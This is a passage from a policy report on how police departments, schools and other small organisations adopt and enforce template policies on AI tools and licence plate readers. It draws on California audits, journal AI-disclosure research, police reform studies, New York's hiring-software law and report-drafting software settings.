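The most serious leftover from the state's model is its definition of a hot list, which includes cars owned by "persons of interest". The statute permits alerts only for missing or endangered people, people with outstanding warrants, people associated with human trafficking, and stolen vehicles or plates. The college copied the wide definition, although its section on operations gives the narrow list correctly. A detective could therefore add a car in good faith and break the law. The statute separately allows police to use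 the system in a criminal investigation when they have reasonable suspicion, and a prosecutor might argue that this covers some of these alerts. Prosecutors cannot use evidence that comes from a forbidden use, and deliberate misuse is a crime.

The college's policy has all nine required items, but the statute also requires departments to send the State Police a yearly report, post that report and the policy online, and make the public aware of the system. The state's model has no clause on any of these duties, and none of the three departments added one. The college did post its policy as an ordinary web page.

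Albemarle County Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2025) comes from a Lexipol manual and does not use the state's wording. It makes one commander responsible for the yearly report and the public notice, and it opens with a table of approval dates. But it does not require updating the hot list every 24 hours or ban selling the data, both among the nine required items. The county may cover these in separate procedures. A chief could assemble a complete policy in an afternoon by reading the state's text alongside Albemarle's.

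These policies are too few to show how common such leftovers are, but they suggest that departments readily fill in who does what and seldom question a number or definition that already looks finished. A template author who wants a local decision should therefore leave a blank. Some adopters will forget to fill it in, but "audit ___% of searches" is easier to spot as a mistake than a 5% that nobody reconsidered.

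### Compliant in Ohio, with a gap

A template can also leave gaps even when it is copied correctly. Ohio's model policy satisfies the state's mandate but does not cover cases like *William A.*, in which the dyslexic student earned good grades without learning to read. KJK, the law firm that pointed out this gap, bases its advice on the difference between tools that help a student learn a skill and tools that hide the lack of it. Dictation software has always hidden some weaknesses, but AI can hide them so well that a good grade is no longer strong evidence of what a student can do.

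KJK notes that the AI tools were only one of several accommodations the court considered, so a district could lose a similar case even if no chatbot were involved. Federal special education law already applies, so an AI policy need not repeat it. Repeating it may still help, because classroom teachers decide whether a student may use a chatbot, and they are more likely to have read the district's AI policy than an appeals court's decision.

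The policy could cover most of the gap with one clause for any student with an individualised education program (IEP), the written plan that federal law requires for children in special education: "Before the student uses AI for schoolwork, the IEP team must record which skill the tool supports and how the school will test that skill without it." In a district of 1,000 students, perhaps 150 have such a plan. If the clause adds ten minutes to each student's yearly meeting, it would take 25 hours a year. That is a burden for a small district, but probably a smaller one than a lawsuit.

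KJK identifies other parts of the model that need local changes. Teachers may not put student records into a tool unless the contract gives the school control over the data, so each district needs its own list of tools with suitable contracts. Columbus City Schools made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service for this reason and has no agreement that would let staff put student data into the consumer version of ChatGPT. The model also refers to Braden's Law, an Ohio statute on sexual extortion that people often mistake for a law on deepfakes, though it has no AI provisions. The federal Take It Down Act does cover AI-made intimate images, and its requirement that platforms remove them took effect in May 2026, after Ohio had published its model.

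### San Diego bans AI reports, then looks for a supplier

California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, requires police who use AI to write any part of a report to disclose this on every page. *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a summary by the law firm LCW, gives 1 January 2026 as the deadline for every agency to adopt a policy. The San Diego Police Department's order *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), dated 31 December, bans AI-written reports and explains that the law requires a policy "whether the Department has AI programs in use or not".

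In June 2026 the San Diego Police Department extended the ban to search warrants and all other official documents. Officers could not upload official information to any AI program, including Copilot, and the city's permission to use a tool did not count as permission from the department.

Seven weeks later, the department issued a request for information, dated 31 July, about software to help officers write reports, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The request was for planning only and did not invite bids. By October the police chief, Scott Wahl, was arguing that AI could speed up report writing, while the officers' union wanted the city to fund staffing first (Aarons, 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*).

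A department can sensibly forbid unapproved tools while it looks for one to approve, and the June order allows for later directives that permit a use. But a ban contains none of the rules the department will need when it lifts the ban. SB 524 requires the software to log who used AI on a report, who edited it and which video it drew on, and somebody will have to check those logs. The department should write these rules before signing the contract, while it can still refuse a product that can't meet them.

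The union's objection also shows why consultation should come before approval. The union objects to the money and staffing involved, so rewording the AI policy would not resolve its complaint. A chief who hears this early can take the purchase and the policy to the council as separate questions.

The San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* bars officers from using AI for anything they must swear to, such as incident reports, but lets the chief suspend this rule temporarily for report-writing pilots. A template could copy this convenient exception. However, it lets one person lift the most important restriction in the policy, so a town that adopts it should add an end date and require a report to the council.

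### Who keeps the text current

Somebody has to notice when the law or a product changes, somebody has to write and send new wording, and somebody with authority has to adopt it. In small organisations, any of these jobs can easily go unassigned.

Subscribers pay Lexipol to track the law, and in its notes to the 2024 sample Lexipol promises to follow AI bills across the states. Departments still have to get the new wording to their officers. The El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026), a training bulletin, passes on a Lexipol clause about AI in reports. It is dated 16 April, three and a half months after California's deadline. The clause may already have been in the manual for some time, but a patrol officer is much more likely to see a two-page bulletin than a change to clause 322.7.

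Users of a free template usually have to watch the law themselves. The college in Northern Virginia gives this job to its plate-reader manager, who may be a sergeant and must "stay abreast of current case law and legislation". Two months after the date on the college's policy, a new part of the Code of Virginia took effect, requiring contracts with plate-reader vendors to specify that the data belongs to the police and that the vendor will immediately report any subpoena for it. The college doesn't have to change its policy, but the manager has to know to check the contract.

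Agencies sometimes withdraw guidance that a policy cites. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Education published guidance on how AI in schools could discriminate against disabled students, which it has since withdrawn. A district policy that still cites the guidance is out of date, although the laws behind the guidance still apply.

Changes in products are harder to catch, because a software update can add an AI assistant to a school's records system and the template's author won't notify the school. The best defence is probably a contract term requiring vendors to announce new AI features. Whoever renews a contract can also redo the inventory for that product each time.

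A police chief can usually adopt new wording alone, but an Ohio school board must amend a policy by the same open-session vote it needed to adopt it. KJK notes that most boards consider a policy at two meetings because of custom and board rules, not state law. With monthly meetings, even an obvious correction takes a month or two. A board could allow itself to make a correction at a single meeting when a change in the law requires it.

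Template writers often keep poor records of their changes. Of the 36 school guidance documents that Memon and colleagues read, 72% had no version history and only 47% included a commitment to a review cycle. Ohio's had neither. A district that copied from one of these documents in 2024 cannot easily find out what has changed since without comparing the two texts line by line.

Virginia's plate-reader model has the same weakness. The state's text carries a revision date of 9 July 2025, but Frederick County's version took effect on 1 July. The sheriff's office may have worked from an earlier draft, or updated its order later and kept the old date. Neither document lists its changes, so readers can't tell which happened. Staunton does better because the first page of its order gives both the new date, 7 August 2026, and the date of the version it replaces, 19 February. Adding the reason for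 the change would make it a good model.

### One wrong clause in 1,000 policies

If 1,000 organisations adopt a template with a wrong clause and 90% keep the default wording, 900 policies will contain the error. The number that stay wrong depends on how many adopters apply the author's correction.

| Share of the 900 that apply the correction | Policies still wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 90 |
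| 70% | 270 |
| 40% | 540 |

If the same 1,000 organisations had each written their own policy and one in ten had got this point wrong, 100 policies would contain the error. So if a template goes out with the mistake, more than 800 of its 900 adopters (89%) must correct their copies for it to leave fewer wrong policies than separate drafting would have.

Mistakes last longer, however, when organisations write their own policies. The 100 policies would all be worded differently, and nobody would have a list of them, so each organisation would have to discover its own error, perhaps through a complaint or a lawsuit. If a fifth of those still in error found and fixed it each year, about half of the 100 would still have it after three years. With a template, one defence lawyer or parent can find the mistake for every organisation that uses it.

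An expert author is also less likely to make the mistake, so these figures are more a reason to improve updates than to avoid templates. An author can get more organisations to apply a correction by sending the old and new wording side by side with the reason for the change, as Lexipol does. A clerk who has renumbered the policy can then still find the sentence to replace.

None of this works unless the author knows whom to tell. A subscription company has a customer list. The author of a free download may not know who uses it, but could ask for an email address on the download page. Adopters can guard against missing an update by noting the template's version date on the first page of their own policy and checking the author's website every year for a newer version.

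## Whether adopted policies change what people do

Staff may carry on as before even after a template's author has corrected a clause and every adopter has updated its policy. There seems to be no study of whether people in small organisations follow an AI template. The nearest evidence is about licence plate readers in California, academic journals, police use of force and hiring software in New York City.

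### Plate readers in California

Since 2016 a California law, SB 34, has required public agencies that use automated licence plate readers to publish a policy on them. The policy must cover six subjects, such as who may use the system, how the agency will monitor it and how long it will keep the data. The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) combines a statewide survey with a close examination of four agencies, providing evidence on uptake, completeness and compliance for a single rule.

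The survey went to 391 police and sheriff's departments, and 381 replied. Of the 230 that used plate readers, 96% said they had a policy. At least 70% of those departments (about 155, or two-thirds of all users) said they had posted it on their website, as the law requires. The auditors did not verify these answers.

A direct review of the policies at the four agencies found that the Los Angeles police had none. The Fresno police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs had policies, but some required items were missing or unclear. The official in charge of the Los Angeles system had believed that the department's general IT rules covered it, so an official can honestly report a policy that does not exist. Sacramento had left out the required restrictions on selling data because it did not sell any. Any adopter might delete a clause for the same reason.

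All four departments were deficient, but four is a small sample. If 47% of the state's 230 users were deficient, four departments drawn at random would all be deficient about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A random sample would therefore have shown, at 95% confidence, only that at least 47% of users, or about 108 departments, were deficient. The sample also wasn't random. A legislative committee named the four agencies after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed legislators evidence that police were ignoring the law, so the four may have been worse than average.

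State law also required audits, but none of the four agencies had audited its staff's searches of the plate records.

| Agency | Audit clause in its policy | Why nobody had audited searches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresno | Audits "on a regular basis" | The system's administrator thought the audit division did it, and the sergeant there had not heard of the duty |
| Los Angeles | No policy | Only the software contractor could extract the search records |
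| Marin | Did not specify who would audit or how often | The administrator did not know the law required it |
| Sacramento | Periodic audits of searches | The last administrator's predecessor had not mentioned it, and the new one cited a lack of staff |

The records would have been hard to audit anyway. In Sacramento, staff had left both the case number and the reason blank in 66% of searches. Los Angeles officers had to fill in a case number, but some typed only "investigation".

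The auditors also searched each agency's internal affairs files back to 2016 and found no case of plate-reader misuse. They did not count this as evidence of good behaviour, because nobody had been looking for misuse.

In StateScoop's *Calif. police aren't protecting license plate data well, audit finds*, EFF researcher Dave Maass offered one explanation for the weak policies, which was that many departments buy identical texts from companies like Lexipol. Lexipol was selling a plate-reader policy in California by then, since police in Citrus Heights had one dated July 2017. Marin's plate-reader policy of March 2021 also carries Lexipol's copyright line. But the auditors had read an earlier version, from July 2019, and their findings do not mention who drafted it. Lexipol may have written one of the three deficient texts, but there is no proof that it wrote any.

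### After the California audit

The California State Auditor recommended that the legislature have the state's justice department write a template for local police. Legislators introduced a bill to do so in 2020 and two more in 2021. Both 2021 bills died, according to the auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses*.

Later bills proposed auditing agencies. SB 274, a 2025 bill, would have required the justice department to audit randomly chosen agencies each year to see whether they had a lawful policy (California Assembly, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to limits on keeping and sharing the data and saying that the budget had no money for the audits, according to Piedmont Exedra's *'Don't Flock me'*. A 2026 bill, SB 1013, proposed random audits of whether agencies were following their own policies (California Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026). It also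 failed, and CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) counts five failed attempts to regulate the cameras.

In October 2026 three police associations proposed their own rules, with yearly certification, state audits and a criminal offence for misuse (Putman, 2026, *Calif. law enforcement groups propose ALPR policy framework*). Police groups had opposed the earlier bills, so their support for state audits is a real change in their position.

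Without a state template, the four agencies repaired their own policies. Fresno reported its first audit in June 2021, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses*. Marin's 2021 policy filled the gap the auditors had found by naming the person who would audit searches and setting a yearly interval. But its sharing clause allowed staff to give plate data to "other law enforcement or prosecutorial agencies" without limiting this to California agencies, as state law does. Residents sued the sheriff that October over sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies. The 2022 settlement came with a new draft of the policy, which also carried Lexipol's copyright line.

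Los Angeles issued its first plate-reader policy in December 2020. The current version requires the police department's Audit Division to make "periodic" checks of how staff use the data. By July 2026 the division had issued one report, in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). The IT bureau does review some search terms every month, which is more than anyone did in 2019. One report in five and a half years is arguably periodic, so the department may not have broken the policy. The inspector general now wants the policy to require a yearly audit.

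The inspector general also collected data on what happens to drivers, which is rare. In August and September 2025, in-car alerts led officers to 337 stolen vehicles. Another 161 alerts matched the plate correctly, but the vehicle turned out not to be stolen. These figures can't show whether the policy helped, because there are no comparable figures from before it.

A broader check took place in San Mateo County, where 18 local operators ran more than 580 cameras in March 2026. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026) found many of the same deficiencies the state auditor had found elsewhere six years earlier. Many of the required policies were incomplete or no longer described what the agency did. Sharing with other states had improved, mostly, according to the jurors, because Flock Safety, the main camera supplier, had tightened its default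 settings. At least two of the operators, Daly City and Foster City, have plate-reader policies that carry Lexipol's copyright line. The copyright line doesn't make Lexipol responsible for the county's deficiencies, since customers can edit the text and have to run the system themselves.

Departments that check do find breaches. An internal audit in San Francisco found that police had searched Flock cameras on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. A low number of known breaches may therefore reflect either good behaviour or a lack of audits, and a council should find out which before treating it as evidence of compliance.

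Even a duty as simple as putting a policy online is easy to neglect. A different California law, AB 481, requires police to post their policies on military equipment. Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) looked for these policies on the websites of all 58 sheriffs, the 50 largest city police departments and other agencies. They reported in *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481* that many had not posted them. Both work for the AFSC, which campaigns on policing, but anyone can check this finding on the agencies' websites.

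### Academic journals

Research on academic journals covers far more organisations and deals directly with generative AI. He and Bu (2025) collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025, then looked for signs of AI in 5.2 million papers that these journals had published since 2021. Their paper, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2026.

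About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those (3,556) let authors use it if they disclosed it. Another 27 banned it, two allowed it without requiring disclosure, and the other 1,529 did not mention it. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

These figures overstate how many people wrote a policy. Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley each issue AI rules for their journals centrally, and Elsevier supplies a standard declaration with blanks for the tool and the purpose. Journal editors therefore often have a policy that someone else wrote, as police chiefs with Lexipol manuals do. Because He and Bu count journals separately even when they share a text, their 3,585 policies may represent a few dozen independent decisions.

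Word frequencies were the main measure of AI use. Chatbots favour certain adjectives, so the mix of adjectives in a large group of abstracts gives an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. AI use rose steeply from 2023 at journals with and without a policy, and monthly growth rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

He and Bu could search the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that in that quarter about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed such signs.

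He and Bu accept that formulaic technical prose and the style of non-native English speakers can look like AI. But even if half the apparent AI use were false alarms, there would still be 20 papers that used AI for each disclosure, so the conclusion about disclosure would hold. Three other detection methods also showed a rise in apparent AI use.

The count of disclosures is less reliable. He and Bu describe the 76 as disclosures in the methods or acknowledgments sections, although they mention author statements elsewhere. Many journals ask for the declaration in a separate section just before the references, so a search that missed that section would undercount disclosures. Some authors may also have complied without disclosing anything, because several publishers exempt help with grammar and style. Neither problem seems likely to explain a 40-fold gap.

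He and Bu's figures give little support for their view that policies may be guiding some authors towards disclosure. They base this view on the rising rate of disclosure. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly what chance would produce, since about 70% of all journals had one.

He and Bu's finding that policies did not reduce AI use is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests, because most of the policies permit AI use. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing. If a policy persuaded authors to use AI only for polishing instead of generating whole paragraphs, it would have succeeded, but He and Bu's method could not have detected the change. They also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers. Finally, authors often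 finish a paper before choosing a journal, so one publisher's rule may affect papers sent to another. Journals with and without policies would then look alike even though the rules had worked.

A school can give teachers an approved chatbot, see what they type into it and discipline them, whereas a journal editor sees only the finished paper. But employees and authors have a similar temptation to stay silent about using AI. He and Bu cite research in which people trusted or respected a colleague less after learning of the colleague's AI use. An officer who must declare AI use to a sceptical sergeant faces the same loss of trust or respect as an author who must declare it to a reviewer, so a template that requires disclosure should specify that disclosure alone will not count against anyone.

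### Police use of force

Police rules on force have a longer record, and researchers have tested some reforms in randomised trials. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit American Institutes for Research, covers the 18 studies that met its standards out of 4,510 records screened. Half were randomised trials.

On average, officers or agencies that had a reform used force 11% less than those that did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 25% less to 5% more, so the average effect could be zero. Complaints were 18% lower, with an interval from 39% lower to 12% higher. For a new, similar reform, Jefferys and colleagues expect anything from 35% less force to 22% more.

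Hardly any of this evidence is about written rules. Of the 18 studies, ten tested body cameras, five tested training, and one looked at hiring officers with more education. The two that came closest to testing a written policy were one on allowing or forbidding weapons such as Tasers and one on federal oversight and court rulings. Few studies checked whether officers had carried out the reform, so a weak result may mean that the reform was a bad idea or that officers didn't carry it out.

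The review contains a hint about mandates. In the two studies where officers or departments volunteered, force and complaints fell by 31%. In the ten where participation was compulsory, the published average is a fall of 0.1%, which looks like a misprint because the interval around it (27% lower to 16% higher) is centred on a fall of about 8%. Jefferys and colleagues warn that the difference between voluntary and compulsory reforms is not statistically significant. A state that requires a template should still expect a smaller effect than the template's author sees among keen early adopters, if only because they would probably have improved anyway.

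Two other analyses compare departments' written rules with the number of people their officers kill. The better known is by Campaign Zero, a reform group, which examined the policies of 91 large American city departments in 2016. Each additional restriction, such as a ban on chokeholds, was associated with 15% fewer killings. In 2020 the group's "8 Can't Wait" campaign claimed that adopting all eight of its restrictions could cut police killings by 72%. That figure comes from compounding the 15% reduction eight times, since 0.85 to the power of eight is about 0.27. The calculation assumes that the correlation is entirely causal and that the eighth rule reduces killings by the same percentage as the first. But a city that adopts strict rules probably also has a chief who enforces them, and the calculation attributes the whole difference to the written rules.

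In a more careful study, published in *Public Administration Review* in 2017, the political scientists Jay Jennings and Meghan Rubado compared several policies with rates of gun deaths caused by officers. The policy that stood out required officers to file a report whenever they pointed a gun at someone, even without firing. Departments with that rule had significantly lower rates. This is also a correlation, but it makes sense because the reports give supervisors a record to ask about. The rule is a good model for an AI clause, such as one requiring officers to save the chatbot's draft, which works in much the same way.

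A strictly worded policy can still fail to change what people do. New York's police department banned chokeholds in 1993, including any pressure on the throat or windpipe that might hinder breathing. The city's Civilian Complaint Review Board published *A Mutated Rule* in 2014, a few months after Eric Garner died when an officer put him in a chokehold. The report counted 1,128 chokehold allegations from January 2009 to June 2014, though allegations are not proven cases. The board concluded that it and the department had gradually come to interpret the rule more narrowly than its text, often looking for proof that the hold had restricted breathing. The wording of the ban was not the main problem. The department did enforce its 1972 ban on shooting at moving vehicles, and shootings then fell sharply.

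### New York City's hiring law

New York City imposed a legal duty on employers directly, without giving them a model policy to copy. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool that "substantially" assists a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

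The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects each group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, but rejected candidates can show the published ratio to a lawyer.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. The compliance rate can't be worked out from the 4.6% that published audits, because each employer decides whether its own tool "substantially" assists a decision and is therefore covered. The other 373 employers may not have used such a tool, may have decided that theirs did not count, or may have broken the law. Virginia's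 facial recognition law had the same problem.

Enforcement depended largely on complaints, and candidates seldom know that software rejected them. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Staff at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

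A template would have made the notices easier to write, but would not have changed who decided whether a notice was due. The remedy, as in Virginia, is a compulsory one-line return from every employer. Investigators could then look for false answers instead of trying to interpret the absence of a notice.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI, or staff use of tools that their organisation has not approved, is the hardest kind of non-compliance to measure because it leaves no record at work, so most figures come from surveys. One of the largest is *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to breaking their employer's rules with it, such as by putting company information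 into a free public tool. About 57% said they hid their use of AI or presented its work as their own, and 66% said they had relied on its output without checking it.

In the same survey, only about 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Some of those who admitted breaking rules must therefore have meant other rules, such as those on confidentiality, or a general sense that their boss would object. The survey is nearly two years old, and the tools have improved a lot since. KPMG sells advice on governing AI, so it benefits from alarming figures, but these come from workers' own answers, and people who admit to a stranger that they broke rules are probably not overstating the problem.

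Surveys that count breaches of AI rules can't show whether a policy reduces shadow AI. An employee who pastes a client's letter into a chatbot breaks no AI rule if the firm has none. If the firm adopts a template on Monday and the employee does the same thing on Tuesday, the survey records a new breach, although the employee's behaviour hasn't changed. Researchers comparing behaviour before and after adoption should therefore ask what people did ("Have you put a client's name into a chatbot this month?") without mentioning rules.

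Handlogten, a retired police lieutenant, found no US state rule on unapproved AI that covers local police departments, and no guidance on it from fusion centres, which share intelligence between agencies. There is therefore almost no standard against which to measure what American police do. Illinois's state police bar their own staff from entering criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system, and some states have similar advice for civil servants, but neither applies to a town's officers. Handlogten is now surveying agencies about their AI tools and policies, and the first deadline for replies is in February 2027. He asks for one reply per agency, preferably from command staff, so the survey should give a fair picture of uptake but is less likely to reveal what officers do on their own phones, which their commanders may not know.

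### Symbolic compliance and its rivals

"Institutionalized Organizations", a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation for policies that change little. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Organisations then separate these structures from daily practice so that they can keep working as they like, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school can have a safeguarding policy, a committee and an annual statement while teachers go on much as before.

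In a 1992 article on American civil rights law, Lauren Edelman argued that when a statute is vague about what counts as compliance, employers create visible signs of it, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure. In later work, including the book *Working Law* (2016), she showed that judges came to accept these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers thus helped to define what the law required of them. Such symbolic compliance need not be cynical, since a superintendent can sincerely believe that adopting a policy is all that is required.

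A template may make unenforced policies more common. In the earlier illustration, a template cut the time needed to adopt a policy from 40 hours to 6, but enforcing it still took 20 hours a year. An organisation that only wanted a policy to show its insurer might not have spent 40 hours on one, but it will spend 6. Uptake then rises fastest among the organisations least likely to enforce the policy.

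But at least three other causes could explain why a well-written policy leaves practice unchanged, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | What would fix it | What happened in California |
|---|---|---|
| The text is vague | A clearer clause | "Periodic" allowed one report in Los Angeles, but Sacramento had a specific duty to audit searches and did not do it |
| Nobody monitors | Regular checks from outside | Fresno began reviewing its user accounts when it heard that the state auditors were coming |
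| Nobody has the time or skill | Staff, money or simpler duties | Sacramento blamed staffing, but Los Angeles, with 13,000 users and far more resources, had no policy |
| The policy is for show | A real cost for false compliance | 96% of users reported having a policy, and none of the four agencies had audited searches |

Lack of monitoring fits the evidence best, though the evidence covers only four agencies. Fresno is the strongest case, because its behaviour changed while its staffing and policy text did not. Symbolic compliance is harder to confirm, since the 96% would look the same whether departments only wanted to appear compliant or never got round to the rest. Staff turnover also played a large part, as one official left and the next did not know about the duty. A template can easily guard against this by putting the audit in a post's job description and in a shared calendar.

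Formal structures can also have real effects. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and manager evaluations did little to raise the number of women and Black people in management. Employers that made a particular person or committee responsible for the result had more success, and their training also worked better. This suggests that a template's clause on responsibility matters more than its statement of principles, although few small organisations have a second person to give the job to.

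A policy may help no one even if everyone follows it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguish policies that people ignore from policies that people carry out faithfully but that do nothing to achieve their goal. Officers could type a reason for every plate search, but if the list of stolen cars stayed out of date, the drivers of those 161 cars would be no better off.

### A study that could isolate a template's effect

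None of the studies above compares organisations that adopted a template with similar ones that did not. Whatever leads an organisation to adopt a template may also make it more careful with AI. The best remedy is to choose at random which organisations get the template first.

A state school boards association could do this with districts that ask for help with AI. It would assign them at random to three groups for a year:

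- The first group gets only a list of the subjects that a policy should cover, and writes its own.
- The second gets the full template.
- The third gets the template, and someone from the association checks a sample of staff chatbot use every month.

Comparing the first two groups shows what the ready-made text adds to having any policy, and comparing the second with the third shows what monitoring adds. After a year, every district gets the version that worked best, so nobody loses much by taking part.

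The researchers must measure behaviour in the same way in all three groups. They could take a random sample of prompts from the district's approved chatbot and count how many contain a student's name. That misses what staff do on personal phones, so they also need an anonymous survey. In a list experiment, half the staff see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have put a student's name into a chatbot that the district has not approved", so nobody has to admit to it individually. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff have done it.

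The number of districts the study needs depends on how much compliance varies between them. If the share of prompts that comply with the rule has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across districts, each group needs about 15.7 × (15 ÷ d)² districts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d percentage points between the groups at the 5% significance level.

| Difference in compliance to detect | Districts per group | Total |
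|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 108 |
| 6 points | 98 | 294 |
| 5 points | 142 | 426 |

The middle row matters because some districts that receive the template will not adopt it. If 60% do, and adoption raises compliance by 10 points, the average for the whole group rises by only 6. Researchers should still compare the full randomly assigned groups, because dropping the districts that never adopted would bring back the problem of comparing keen organisations with reluctant ones.

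Even 426 districts would probably be too few to show whether students are safer. If one district in twenty has a serious leak each year, a group of 142 would have about seven on average. A template that prevented half of them would leave three or four, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A study of this size can test compliance, but evidence on outcomes would have to come from several years of incident reports across a whole state.

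A commercial supplier could run a cheaper trial. Lexipol already decides when thousands of agencies receive a new clause. It could send a change that no law requires, such as replacing "should" with "shall" in the rule on checking AI drafts, to a random half of its customers six months before the rest. Researchers could then compare how much officers in the two halves edited their AI drafts, if enough departments shared the drafts. The results would give Lexipol evidence that its sales material lacks and show its customers whether the new wording makes a difference.

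## Training, product settings, logs and audits

A department without compliance staff can put a policy into practice one tool at a time, starting with the tool that could do the most harm. For many police departments, that tool is report-drafting software. California's detailed rules on such software make a good worked example.

### What SB 524 requires

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, covers programs that draft a police report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Each agency must have a policy that requires AI-assisted reports to name every AI program used and to include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The program names and the sentence can go on each page or in the body of the report. The officer must also sign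 to confirm that the facts are correct.

An agency can meet that duty by adopting a template, but it has other duties that a written policy cannot meet. For as long as it keeps the report, it must keep the AI's first draft and a record of who used AI and which recordings the program drew on, and its ability to do this depends on the software. According to a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill required the program to keep the record of use. The final law puts the duty on the agency, so if the software keeps no record, the agency is in breach, not the vendor.

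The law sets no penalty and does not assign anyone to check compliance, so the first person to discover a missing draft will probably be a defence lawyer who asks for it.

### Training

The El Segundo Police Department's training bulletin of April 2026 turns clauses from the department's manual into instructions. It quotes two Lexipol clauses, gives reasons for them, lists the tools officers may use and tells them where to report misuse. Officers can apply one of its reminders, "If you cannot testify to it, do not include it", without knowing anything about AI.

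The bulletin supplies a sentence for disclosing the use of Centerline AI, which it describes as approved by the department. It then gives reasons for a "prohibition" and permits only spell-checking, dictation and records software, provided they write none of the narrative. An officer could reasonably conclude either that Centerline AI is allowed with a disclosure or that it is banned.

The disclosure sentence also replaces some of the statute's words with the product's name. A reader learns at least as much from it, but the statute prescribes the exact wording, so it would be safer to use the statute's sentence unchanged and name the product in a second one. The bulletin doesn't mention keeping the first draft. The full policies, which the bulletin tells officers to read, may cover this, but an officer who reads only the bulletin won't know to keep the draft.

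A one-page bulletin could tell officers whether they may use a particular tool and for which reports, what they must check before signing, what they must save, and whom to ask.

Even a clear bulletin will not teach officers to find mistakes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nobody had trained them to edit AI text, so trained officers might do better. This was also a university exercise, and officers might do worse at the end of a long shift.

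Training should therefore include practice in finding errors. A sergeant could give each officer three short recordings with AI drafts that contain planted errors, and count how many the officer finds. At half an hour per officer, this takes four and a half hours for a department of nine. Preparing the recordings and drafts takes much longer, but a template author could do that once for every adopter. Lexipol's two-minute quizzes mainly test whether an officer knows the rule.

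### Product settings

A department's policy has little effect if the software makes it hard to follow. Draft One, Axon's report-writing program, used to discard the AI's first draft when officers closed the window after copying the text into their report. In July 2025 EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. After California's governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that Axon would have to change the product or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

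Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft. The guide lists the setting as due for release in December 2025 and attributes the change to new legislation. The setting is available to police across the United States, so one state's law has given departments in other states an option they did not have.

The setting that saves drafts is off until an administrator turns it on, because Axon thinks departments should first update their policies and retention schedules. That is sensible in most states. But a California department that leaves the setting off will break the law with its first AI-assisted report, even if its policy is sound, unless officers save the drafts some other way.

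| What the setting controls | What happens if nobody changes it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the AI's first draft | Draft One does not keep it | SB 524 requires the agency to keep it |
| Drafting reports on felonies and arrests | Draft One blocks them | An administrator can lift the block without changing the policy |
| Watching the video, for staff in a newly created role | They can't watch it, but can still draft from the transcript | They can't compare the draft with the video |

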